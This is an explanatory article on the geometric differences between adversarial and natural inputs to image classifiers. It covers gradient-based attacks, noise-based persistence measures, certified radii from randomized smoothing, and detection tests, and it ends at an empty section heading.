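# Geometric and topological differences between adversarial and natural inputs to neural networks

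## Natural inputs, adversarial inputs and decision boundaries

An adversarial input is an image or other input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first reported such inputs for deep networks. Much of the research since then has been geometric, comparing the surroundings of adversarial inputs with those of natural inputs, which come from the data without deliberate change. These surroundings include the labels and scores that the network gives to nearby inputs, and the shape of the boundaries between labels. A measurable difference would help explain why adversarial inputs exist and might provide a way to detect them.

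### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes a list of n numbers and returns a label. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. An image is therefore a point in n-dimensional space, where distance, direction and angle have their ordinary meanings.

The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, written z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. The label is the class with the highest logit. Most networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it doesn't change the label.

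The inputs to which a network assigns the same label form a class region. Together the regions fill the whole input space, because the network labels every point in it, including images of pure static. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, the surface where the two highest logits are equal, so that zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x) and every other logit is lower. If the logits were linear functions, zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, this surface would be flat, and the shortest distance to it from x would be |zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. In a deep network the logits are not linear, so the boundary can curve and no simple formula gives the distance, but attacks on classifiers can also be used to estimate it.

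### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is what the attacker adds to the natural input x. Researchers commonly measure its size in two ways. The l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the natural and perturbed inputs. The l∞ size is the largest change to any single number. If a perturbation changes each of the input's n numbers by ε, its l∞ size is ε but its l2 size is ε√n, which is much larger when n is large.

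| Dataset | Content | n | l2 size if every number changes by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, greyscale | 784 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs in 1,000 classes, here at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 3.88 |

A successful perturbation also needs a definition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions in the literature: the new label must differ from the network's original label, from the true label of the changed image, or from the true label of the original image. These nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. The first is the most convenient for geometry because it needs no true label. It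 defines an adversarial input as a point close to x on the other side of a decision boundary.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. The difference is large on ImageNet, where, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also tried pushing each image towards the class that the network rated least likely, which leads to mistakes more like labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

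### How attackers find them

Most attacks use the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Four attacks come up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, maximises a linear approximation of the loss L within a fixed l∞ size ε, in a single step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the correct label. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.
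- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, climbs the same loss in many small steps and clips the image after each one, so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value. PGD, projected gradient descent, is essentially the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points within the permitted range.
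- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest l2 step that changes the label. It treats the nearby boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss computed from the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave versions for l2, for l∞ and for the number of changed pixels.

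The attacks differ in how far past the decision boundary their adversarial inputs end up. DeepFool stops about as soon as it crosses the boundary. PGD usually keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and can end well inside the wrong class region. Carlini and Wagner's method can also produce adversarial inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Any measurement of the region around adversarial inputs therefore depends partly on the attack that made them, and a result for one attack may not hold for another.

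A natural input also has more than one adversarial neighbour. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped partway along the line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point.

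### Chosen and random perturbations

Small adversarial perturbations can fool a network that tolerates much larger random noise. This contrast motivates most of the geometric work, and it was already present in the first report, by Szegedy and colleagues. They searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that would make a network give an image a label of their choosing, and succeeded with every network and image they tried. For one small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify the entire training set. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3, about five times larger, produced an error of only 5% on that network. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

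Some perturbations also transferred between networks. Adversarial inputs made for a slightly wider network fooled the small one 20.3% of the time, far more often than the much larger random noise did. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial inputs as low-probability "pockets" scattered around natural inputs and very hard to hit by random sampling.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n input numbers, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. For ImageNet inputs and ε = 0.007, that is about 1,050 times m, even though no single number changes noticeably. Random shifts mostly cancel out. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and FGSM, which relies on that assumption, did work. At ε = 0.25,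 it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of its inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), but training on FGSM inputs lowered it to 17.9%.

If adversarial inputs sit in small pockets, a little noise should often restore the original label. If they instead sit just across a broad, nearly flat boundary, in a large class region, their surroundings could closely resemble those of a natural input near the boundary. The early experiments do not settle which picture is more accurate, because they mostly added noise to natural inputs rather than adversarial ones.

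The contrast between chosen and random perturbations is even sharper in larger networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested two standard networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 ImageNet validation images. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the shortest move that changed its label. This simple attack worked on 94.2% of the images for ResNet50 and 97.07% for VGG19. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, drawn from a ball whose radius was ten times the l2 size of the successful attack. Only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19 changed label under any of these perturbations.

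If anything, these figures understate the gap. The attack tried only one direction per image, so the nearest boundary may be closer than the distance recorded, in which case the random perturbations were more than ten times as long as the distance to it. On CIFAR-10, where the same researchers trained a separate network for each pair of classes, random perturbations ten times the size of the attack did much better, affecting a median of about 41% of vulnerable test images. Even then, most individual perturbations didn't change the label. In one example, 83 out of 2,000 changed the label of a cat, and in another, 4 out of 2,000 changed the label of an aeroplane. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because ImageNet has a far larger n, and random directions miss a nearby boundary more often in higher dimensions. That seems likely, though the networks and the number of classes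 also differed.

### How vulnerable image models still are

Recent measurements show little sign that adversarial vulnerability is going away. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested four older networks that are still widely used: ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2, MobileNetV3 and a classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. The test images were photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. The researchers trained a separate copy of each network at each of four image sizes and reported the smallest perturbation size that gave a 90% attack success rate, meaning that the attack made the network misclassify 90% of the inputs it had classified correctly.

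An ordinary ResNet-50 on food photographs of 400 × 400 pixels needed a mean squared change of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶, which is a root-mean-square change of about a third of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The CLIP classifier needed only about a fifth of a grey level. Adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial inputs as well as natural ones, raised the figure for ResNet-50 to about 1.9 grey levels. This is a real gain, but a change of that size would still be hard to see.

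Across all three datasets, larger images needed smaller changes per pixel to fool the networks. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated pictures. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on food photographs, however, the same figures imply that the total l2 size of the perturbation rose from about 0.41 to 0.91, because the larger image has 39 times as many pixel values. The decision boundary therefore moved further away in l2 distance, even though the attack became harder to see.

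Some of this vulnerability does not depend on training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in convolutional networks (a common design for images) with random weights, a single gradient step changes the label of a given input with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, that step has l2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√n, roughly the size of one typical pixel value. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that shrink at a certain rate, and it does not cover trained networks. The result is still evidence against flaws in the training data being the only cause of adversarial inputs.

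### Scoring a test

If a geometric property differs between natural and adversarial inputs, it can be used to detect adversarial ones. The test computes the property for each input and flags the input as adversarial when the value passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold to raise the detection rate generally raises the false positive rate too. The area under the curve (AUC) of detection rate against false positive rate summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious value than a randomly chosen natural one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

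The false positive rate is especially important because natural inputs vastly outnumber adversarial ones in most uses. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a test with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 95 adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 4,995 natural ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged inputs is adversarial.

A property can also differ clearly on average between natural and adversarial inputs and still be a poor guide to whether a single input is adversarial. If its values follow a bell curve for each kind of input, with equal spread and averages one standard deviation apart, a comparison of a thousand inputs of each kind would leave no reasonable doubt that the averages differ. Yet the AUC would be only about 0.76, and at a false positive rate of 5% the test would catch about 26% of adversarial inputs. Such a difference can still be good evidence about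 how the network divides up its input space, but a usable detector needs far less overlap between the two sets of values.

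## Stability and persistence under random noise

A simple way to probe an input's surroundings is to add random noise to the input many times and count how often the network's classification stays the same. This requires neither gradients nor the correct label. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare natural and adversarial inputs, and summarized the result for each input as a single number they call persistence. Bell, Geyer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Statistical Analysis and Data Mining* in February 2025.

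Adversarial inputs were much less persistent than natural ones in most of the networks tested, but more persistent in the simplest networks. It is less clear what low persistence implies about the shape of a class region, because an input can have low persistence just by being close to a boundary.

### The two definitions

Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ adds an independent random amount to each of the input's n numbers, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write C(x) for the label that the network gives to x. The input x is (γ,σ)-stable if a noisy copy x′ keeps that label with probability at least γ:

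P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ.

An image is (0.7, 0.5)-stable, for example, if the network gives at least 70% of its noisy copies the label it gave the original when σ = 0.5. An adversarial input therefore counts as stable if enough of its noisy copies get the same wrong label.

Persistence fixes γ and varies the noise. The γ-persistence of x is the largest σ* such that x is (γ,σ)-stable for every σ below σ*. Any input that doesn't lie exactly on a decision boundary has a persistence above zero, since very weak noise leaves nearly all the copies inside the same class region. (Persistent homology, a method from topology, is unrelated despite the name.)

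A stricter measure would be the radius of the largest ball around x in which every point has the same label. A single thin spike of another class's region could shrink that radius almost to nothing but would hardly affect persistence, because random noise rarely lands in the spike. Bell and colleagues wanted this tolerance because they were interested in the larger features of the region around x. It also means that a highly persistent natural input may still have an adversarial input right next to it.

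In high dimensions, the length of a noise vector is nearly always close to σ√n, so the noisy copies of an input lie in a thin shell around it and almost none lie close to it. At σ = 0.5, the shell has a radius of about 14 for an MNIST image and about 194 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Persistence describes how the network behaves on these shells, which are much farther from the input than a typical adversarial example is.

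### Estimating persistence

Nobody can calculate the probability in the definition exactly for a deep network, but one can estimate it by drawing N noisy copies of the input, running them through the network and taking the fraction that keep the label. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.014 with 1,000 copies and about 0.046 with 100.

To find the persistence, Bell and colleagues search over σ with a bisection method that they call the bracketing algorithm:

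1. Start with a lower noise level of 0.5 and an upper one of 1.5. Halve the lower level until the input is stable there, and double the upper level until it is not.
2. Estimate the fraction of surviving labels at the midpoint of the two levels.
3. If the fraction is within a preset tolerance of γ, return the midpoint. If it is too high, the midpoint becomes the new lower level. If it is too low, the midpoint becomes the new upper level.
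4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to a maximum number of steps.

The method works well if the surviving fraction falls steadily as the noise grows, but this isn't guaranteed. If the fraction dipped below γ and then recovered, the search could settle on a later crossing and overstate the persistence. If a network gives most images of pure static the same label, the surviving fraction for an input with that label may never drop below γ. Its persistence is then infinite, and the search keeps doubling the upper noise level.

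### An input near a flat boundary

Suppose that x lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary and that no other boundary is near enough to matter. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, because the parallel part leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The perpendicular part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is, and the label stays the same unless this number moves the copy more than d towards the boundary. The label therefore stays the same with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t.

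Setting Φ(d/σ) equal to γ and solving for σ gives the persistence:

σ* = d / Φ⁻¹(γ).

Since Φ⁻¹(0.7) is about 0.524, the 0.7-persistence is d/0.524, or about 1.91d. In this case persistence is simply a rescaled distance to the boundary.

Although the formula doesn't include the number of dimensions n, the noise vectors get longer as n grows. At σ = 1.91d their typical length is 1.91d√n, which is about 53 times d on MNIST and about 740 times d on ImageNet. An ImageNet image near a flat boundary would keep its label 70% of the time under noise hundreds of times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. The large gap in length between adversarial and random perturbations is therefore not, on its own, evidence that adversarial inputs lie in small pockets.

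An input can have low persistence because it is close to a boundary or because it is in a narrow pocket. By the formula, an adversarial input only 0.01 past a flat boundary has a 0.7-persistence of about 0.019, even if the class region beyond is enormous. An input in the middle of a narrow pocket could have the same value. To tell these cases apart, we need to measure the distance to the boundary separately or know something about how far past it the attack went. The relation between distance and persistence also changes if the boundary is curved.

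### The choice of γ

Bell and colleagues call their choice of γ = 0.7 arbitrary but give practical reasons for it. The value had to be high enough that some noise level would clearly push the surviving fraction below it, and low enough for the search to settle on a fairly precise σ. A much lower value would fail for the flat boundary, because at least half of the noisy copies stay on the original input's side however strong the noise. The persistence is therefore infinite for any γ of 0.5 or less.

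As γ approaches 1, the persistence shrinks towards zero and depends on increasingly rare label changes. For a flat boundary it is 0.78d at γ = 0.9, 0.43d at γ = 0.99 and 0.32d at γ = 0.999. For the persistence to be above zero at γ = 1, the network would have to assign the same label practically everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space. The number of samples needed for a precise estimate eventually grows without limit. At γ = 0.999, only about one copy in 1,000 changes its label near the threshold, so a sample of 1,000 contains too few changes to estimate the rate precisely.

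Still, in the flat case, γ = 0.7 doesn't give the most precise estimate for a given number of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies, the sampling error in the persistence would be about 8% at γ = 0.7, 4% at 0.9, 5% at 0.99 and 10% at 0.999. Bell and colleagues compared 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 along lines between natural and adversarial images and saw little difference in one case but more in another. They advise against making γ too small.

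### Certified radii and the fit of the flat model

The flat-boundary formula also appears in randomized smoothing, a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a network f with a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is whichever label f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Suppose that f gives its most frequent label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer at every point within l2 distance

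R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). To prove this, Cohen and colleagues fix a perturbation δ and find the worst possible classifier f, the one that gives the top label with probability p_A around x but as rarely as possible around x + δ. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Around x + δ it gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The bound is tight, meaning no larger radius holds for every f with these probabilities.

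An input with a 0.7-persistence of σ* therefore has a certified radius of at least 0.524σ* when the smoothing noise is σ*. If f is linear with two classes, 0.524σ* is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. For other networks, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and f may change its label much closer to x.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the flat model on natural images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, which is in effect a 0.99-persistence. They then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, this error would be 2.33σ from the image, and most images came close to this prediction. For example, a model that mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 should have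 an error about 0.23 away, although typical noise at that level has a length of 5.54 on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs are no closer than one would expect from the error rate in noise.

One of their examples fits the flat-boundary prediction less well. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the poodle region would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached another wrong label, indri (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Either noise changed the panda's label far more often than the poodle count suggests, or the indri region was small or oddly shaped.

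Adversarial training can also increase the distance to the decision boundary without increasing persistence. Ford and colleagues found that one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more robust to noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, and increased the distance to the boundary by more than the flat model would predict.

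These tests on natural images make it reasonable to treat such an image's persistence at high γ as a rough measure of its distance to the boundary. Adversarial inputs could be different, and Bell and colleagues' experiments provide direct evidence on this.

### Handwritten digits

Bell and colleagues began with one MNIST image of a 1 and a small network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. They used BIM to make nine adversarial inputs from the image, one for each wrong digit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each input at each of 100 noise levels up to σ = 1.6. The natural image was very stable, but the adversarial inputs lost their labels quickly, at a rate that depended on the target digit.

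For a larger comparison with the same network, they attacked each of 200 images towards all nine wrong digits, producing 1,800 adversarial inputs, and separately drew 1,800 natural images. The adversarial inputs tended to have much lower 0.7-persistence than the natural images. They published the result as a histogram, without an AUC or detection rate. The adversarial sample is less varied than its size suggests, since each source image appears nine times.

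Bell and colleagues then trained 14 networks of different kinds and attacked them with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, known as L-BFGS after its optimisation routine. For each network they averaged the persistence of 300 natural and 300 adversarial images. The table lists ten of the networks. The perturbation sizes here are l2 sizes, converted from the root-mean-square changes they report.

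| Network | Test accuracy | Average perturbation (l2) | 0.7-persistence, natural | 0.7-persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10-0 | 86.89% | 7.8 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| FC10-2 | 90.77% | 5.0 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| FC10-4 | 92.09% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| FC100-100-10 | 97.31% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FC200-200-10 | 97.61% | 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| C-2 | 95.94% | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.027 |
| C-4 | 97.36% | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
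| C-16 | 98.90% | 3.1 | 0.53 | 0.0994 |
| C-64 | 99.00% | 2.8 | 0.81 | 0.0865 |
| C-512 | 99.22% | 2.8 | 0.793 | 0.0929 |

The FC10 networks have a single layer that connects every pixel to every class. They differ in how heavily training penalised large weights, and FC10-0 had the heaviest penalty. The next two networks have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The C networks are convolutional, and the number in each name is the network's width in channels per layer.

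Adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones at the top of the table and less persistent at the bottom. In FC10-0, they were more than six times as persistent. In the networks with two hidden layers they were slightly less persistent, and in C-512 they were less persistent by a factor of about 8.5. If the averages for the simplest networks hold for individual images, a test that flagged inputs with low persistence as adversarial would do worse than guessing on those networks.

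Bell and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of the perturbation. Fooling a simple, heavily penalised network takes such a large change that the image ends up deep inside the wrong class region, where it is more stable than a typical natural image.

The numbers for FC10-0 fit this account well. A single-layer network has nearly linear logits, so its class regions are convex with flat sides, and an input with 0.7-persistence σ* must lie at least 0.524σ* from the edge of its region. The average natural image is therefore at least 1.0 inside the correct region, and the average adversarial image is at least 6.4 inside the wrong one. These distances add up to 7.4, and the average perturbation is 7.8, so most of the perturbation pushed the image deeper into the wrong region after the label had already changed. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine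 Learning*, notes that this attack produces inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, which is consistent with this.

Perturbation size can't fully explain the differences in persistence, though. FC10-4 and C-4 needed perturbations of almost the same average size, about 3.4, yet the adversarial images were about 62 times as persistent in FC10-4. The convolutional networks needed somewhat larger perturbations than the networks with two hidden layers, but their adversarial images were much less persistent. Some property of the network, or of where the attack stops in it, must also matter.

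The low persistence of adversarial inputs has two obvious possible explanations. In convolutional networks, the attack may stop just past the decision boundary. If the boundary of C-512 were flat, an adversarial persistence of 0.0929 would correspond to a distance of only 0.05 from it. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), which covers up parts of images instead of adding noise, similarly attributes the sensitivity of adversarial inputs to their closeness to decision boundaries. Alternatively, the region of the wrong class may be narrow around the adversarial input, so noise in many directions pushes the input out of it. Bell and colleagues favour this second explanation and regard the low persistence as strong evidence that adversarial inputs arise inside cones or other sharply curved regions.

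The averages in the table aren't enough to decide between the two. Comparing natural and adversarial inputs at the same distance from the boundary would help, because under the flat model they should be equally persistent. Bell and colleagues come closer to this comparison by measuring persistence along a line from a natural image to an adversarial one.

The values for natural images also require caution. The average perturbation for C-512 was 2.8, and an image at that distance from a flat boundary would have a 0.7-persistence of about 5.3, but the measured average was 0.793. The attack may have overshot or aimed at a distant class. But noise at σ = 0.793 also has a length of about 22, enough to obscure much of the digit, so the noisy copies may fall into class regions that have little to do with the nearest boundary. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a small network classified about half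 of the images correctly at σ = 1, which suggests that natural persistence on MNIST is often limited by how much noise the digits can take before they become illegible. Adversarial inputs in the convolutional networks lose their labels at much lower noise levels.

The natural average of 3.33 for C-2 also stands out, since the next network up has 0.35. A few images with very large persistence could produce such an average.

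### Goldfinches on ImageNet

For larger images, Bell and colleagues used two pretrained ImageNet networks, AlexNet and VGG16. They attacked validation images of goldfinches with six methods, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, aiming for 28 randomly chosen target classes. For each successful attack, they compared the 0.7-persistence of the adversarial image with that of its source. MIFGSM in the table is BIM with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. The results for PGD were the same as for BIM.

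| Network | Attack | Root-mean-square change | 0.7-persistence, natural | 0.7-persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | all six | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| AlexNet | BIM | 0.0188 | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| AlexNet | MIFGSM | 0.0240 | 0.0159 | 0.0053 |
| VGG16 | all six | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| VGG16 | BIM | 0.0181 | 0.0145 | 0.0012 |
| VGG16 | MIFGSM | 0.0238 | 0.0149 | 0.0018 |

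Natural images were about 3 times as persistent as adversarial ones on AlexNet and about 13 times as persistent on VGG16. Of the attacks listed, MIFGSM made the largest changes and produced the most persistent adversarial images. This would be expected if perturbation size explained persistence, but persistence differed much less between attacks than between natural and adversarial images.

The absolute values are hard to believe as they stand. The root-mean-square change of a perturbation and the standard deviation σ of noise both measure the typical change per pixel value, so they can be compared directly if they are in the same units. On MNIST, the natural persistence of C-512 is about eight times the average change made by the attack. For VGG16 the two are almost equal, with a persistence of 0.0146 and an average change of 0.0154. Taken literally, this means that random noise slightly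 weaker than the attacks would make a natural goldfinch lose its label 30% of the time. Yet on similar networks, random perturbations ten times as long as a successful attack hardly ever changed an image's label.

Bell and colleagues' own plots raise the same doubt. They count the labels given to goldfinch images with added noise for σ between 0 and 2, and describe a gradual decline in the natural label and a faster one in the adversarial label. If the natural persistence were 0.0146 on that scale, the natural label would fall below 70% within the first 1% of the range. Neither the preprint nor Bell's dissertation gives the units for the table. Standard preprocessing for ImageNet networks divides pixel values by roughly 0.225, but this would explain only a factor of about four in the discrepancy.

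Other work also suggests that ImageNet networks can tolerate far more noise than 0.0146, which is less than four grey levels out of 255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with noise of σ = 0.25. By the two-class formula, this requires the network to assign the correct label to about 97.7% of an image's noisy copies. They had trained their networks on noisy images, so the comparison with VGG16 is not fair, but the gap is very large.

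If the natural and adversarial columns share the same unknown unit, the ratios between them still hold, and the direction of the result is fairly credible because it is the same for both networks and every attack listed. It is harder to say how general the result is, because all the source images come from one class and the networks date from 2012 and 2014. The table also contains only averages, without the spread of values needed to work out a detection rate or a false positive rate.

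### Weak and strong noise in CLIP

With newer models, changing the strength of the noise can completely change the result. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied classifiers built on CLIP, which compare an image's features with those of written class names. Instead of counting how many predicted labels stayed the same, they measured drift, the distance an image's features move when noise is added. They made most of the adversarial images with PGD, usually changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

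Under weak noise, the features of adversarial images moved slightly less than those of natural images. An earlier defence, Test-Time Counterattack, relies on this "false stability" to spot adversarial images. As the noise grew, the pattern reversed, and under strong noise the features of adversarial images moved much further than those of natural images. Malik and colleagues saw the same reversal with uniform and Gaussian noise, on several datasets and for attacks of different sizes.

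A crossover is hard to reconcile with flat boundaries. In the flat model, an input keeps its label with probability Φ(d/σ), so the input further from its boundary is more stable at every noise level, and the curves for two inputs never cross. A confined region could produce a crossover, because weak noise would leave the noisy copies inside it while strong noise would carry most of them out. Malik and colleagues give essentially this explanation. However, feature drift is a different quantity from label survival, so it supports the existence of pockets in input space only indirectly.

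Without noise, CLIP classified 76.1% of natural images and 0.01% of adversarial images correctly, averaged over eight datasets. With uniform noise of up to 48/255 per pixel value, twelve times the attack's limit, it classified 60.5% of the adversarial images correctly and about 65.5% of the natural ones, the latter figure inferred from the published averages. So at least 60% of the adversarial images lost their wrong label under one random draw, while accuracy on natural images fell by only about 11 percentage points. Noise no larger than the attack had almost no effect, so if these adversarial inputs sit in pockets, the pockets are wide enough for the inputs to stay inside under a little noise.

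*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes adding weak Gaussian noise, of a few percent, to detect manipulated medical scans, on the assumption that the network's prediction will shift more for an attacked scan than for a clean one. In CLIP, a weak-noise test based on this assumption would tend to flag natural images instead of adversarial ones. When Malik and colleagues replaced the weak-noise test in Test-Time Counterattack with a strong-noise one, accuracy on natural images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, because the defence interfered with fewer of them. Accuracy on adversarial images stayed at about 70%. The new test still flagged nearly 10% of natural images, and the attacks were not designed to evade it.

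The difference in drift largely disappeared in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the test by Malik and colleagues can't be used on those models. They take the smaller difference as a sign that adversarial training removes the fragile regions where adversarial inputs otherwise sit.

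## Stability along a straight line between two inputs

Researchers can test whether low persistence comes from a nearby boundary or a narrow class region by moving in small steps from a natural image to its adversarial version and comparing points on either side of the boundary. Bell and colleagues did this on ImageNet and found that persistence dropped at the boundary and stayed low beyond it. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) measured the distance to the nearest boundary along similar lines on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial images were slightly further from it than natural ones. Together, the results suggest that the boundary bends in favour of the natural class, but they come from different networks and datasets.

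### The procedure, and the profile of a flat boundary

If x is the natural image and x′ the adversarial one, the points on the line between them are the weighted averages

x(t) = (1 − t)x + tx′,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, for example, every pixel is halfway between its natural and its adversarial value. The researcher runs the network at evenly spaced values of t, finds the two neighbouring steps between which the label changes, and narrows down the crossing point by repeated halving. Persistence, or the distance to the nearest boundary, can then be measured at each step. Points past the crossing already have a wrong label, so they are adversarial inputs too, with smaller perturbations than x′.

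The line from an adversarial image to its source is very short. Roth and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10 attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, its length averaged only 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

Suppose that a line of length L crosses a single flat boundary at t = c, at an angle θ to the boundary. The point x(t) is then |t − c|·L·sin θ from the boundary, and its 0.7-persistence is about 1.91 times that distance. As t increases, persistence falls linearly to zero at the crossing and then rises at the same rate. A smaller angle makes both slopes shallower by the same factor. The two ends therefore differ in persistence only if the crossing is off-centre, and the natural image is c/(1 − c) times as persistent as the adversarial one.

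### From goldfinch to indigo bunting

Bell and colleagues started with a photograph of a goldfinch and used BIM to make VGG16 label it an indigo bunting, another small bird. Along the straight line from the photograph to the adversarial image, the 0.7-persistence dropped near the point where the label changed and stayed low for the rest of the line. On a second line, to an adversarial image that VGG16 labelled an alligator lizard, persistence also changed mainly where the label changed.

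They conclude that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, since persistence would otherwise be roughly the same on both sides. A single flat boundary can't produce a steep drop on one side and a much slower recovery on the other. The drop alone is not evidence of curvature, because persistence falls to zero at any smooth boundary. An input exactly on the boundary keeps its label in only about half of its noisy copies, even when the noise is weak. A plot with widely spaced steps can miss this dip.

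A line that ends soon after the crossing would also show low persistence from there on, because it stays close to the boundary. For a flat boundary to produce the average persistence values for BIM, the crossing would have to be about 92% of the way along the line on VGG16, where natural goldfinches were about 12 times as persistent as adversarial ones. On AlexNet, where the ratio was about 3.2, the crossing would have to be only 76% of the way along.

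Some attacks do stop this close to the boundary. DeepFool does, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes another, the Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. BIM usually overshoots the boundary, so a crossing at 92% would be surprising, though it is possible because an attack aimed at one particular class out of 1,000 may only just reach that class. The average crossing point over many goldfinch lines would largely settle this, but Bell and colleagues show persistence profiles for only two lines.

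### How much curvature is needed

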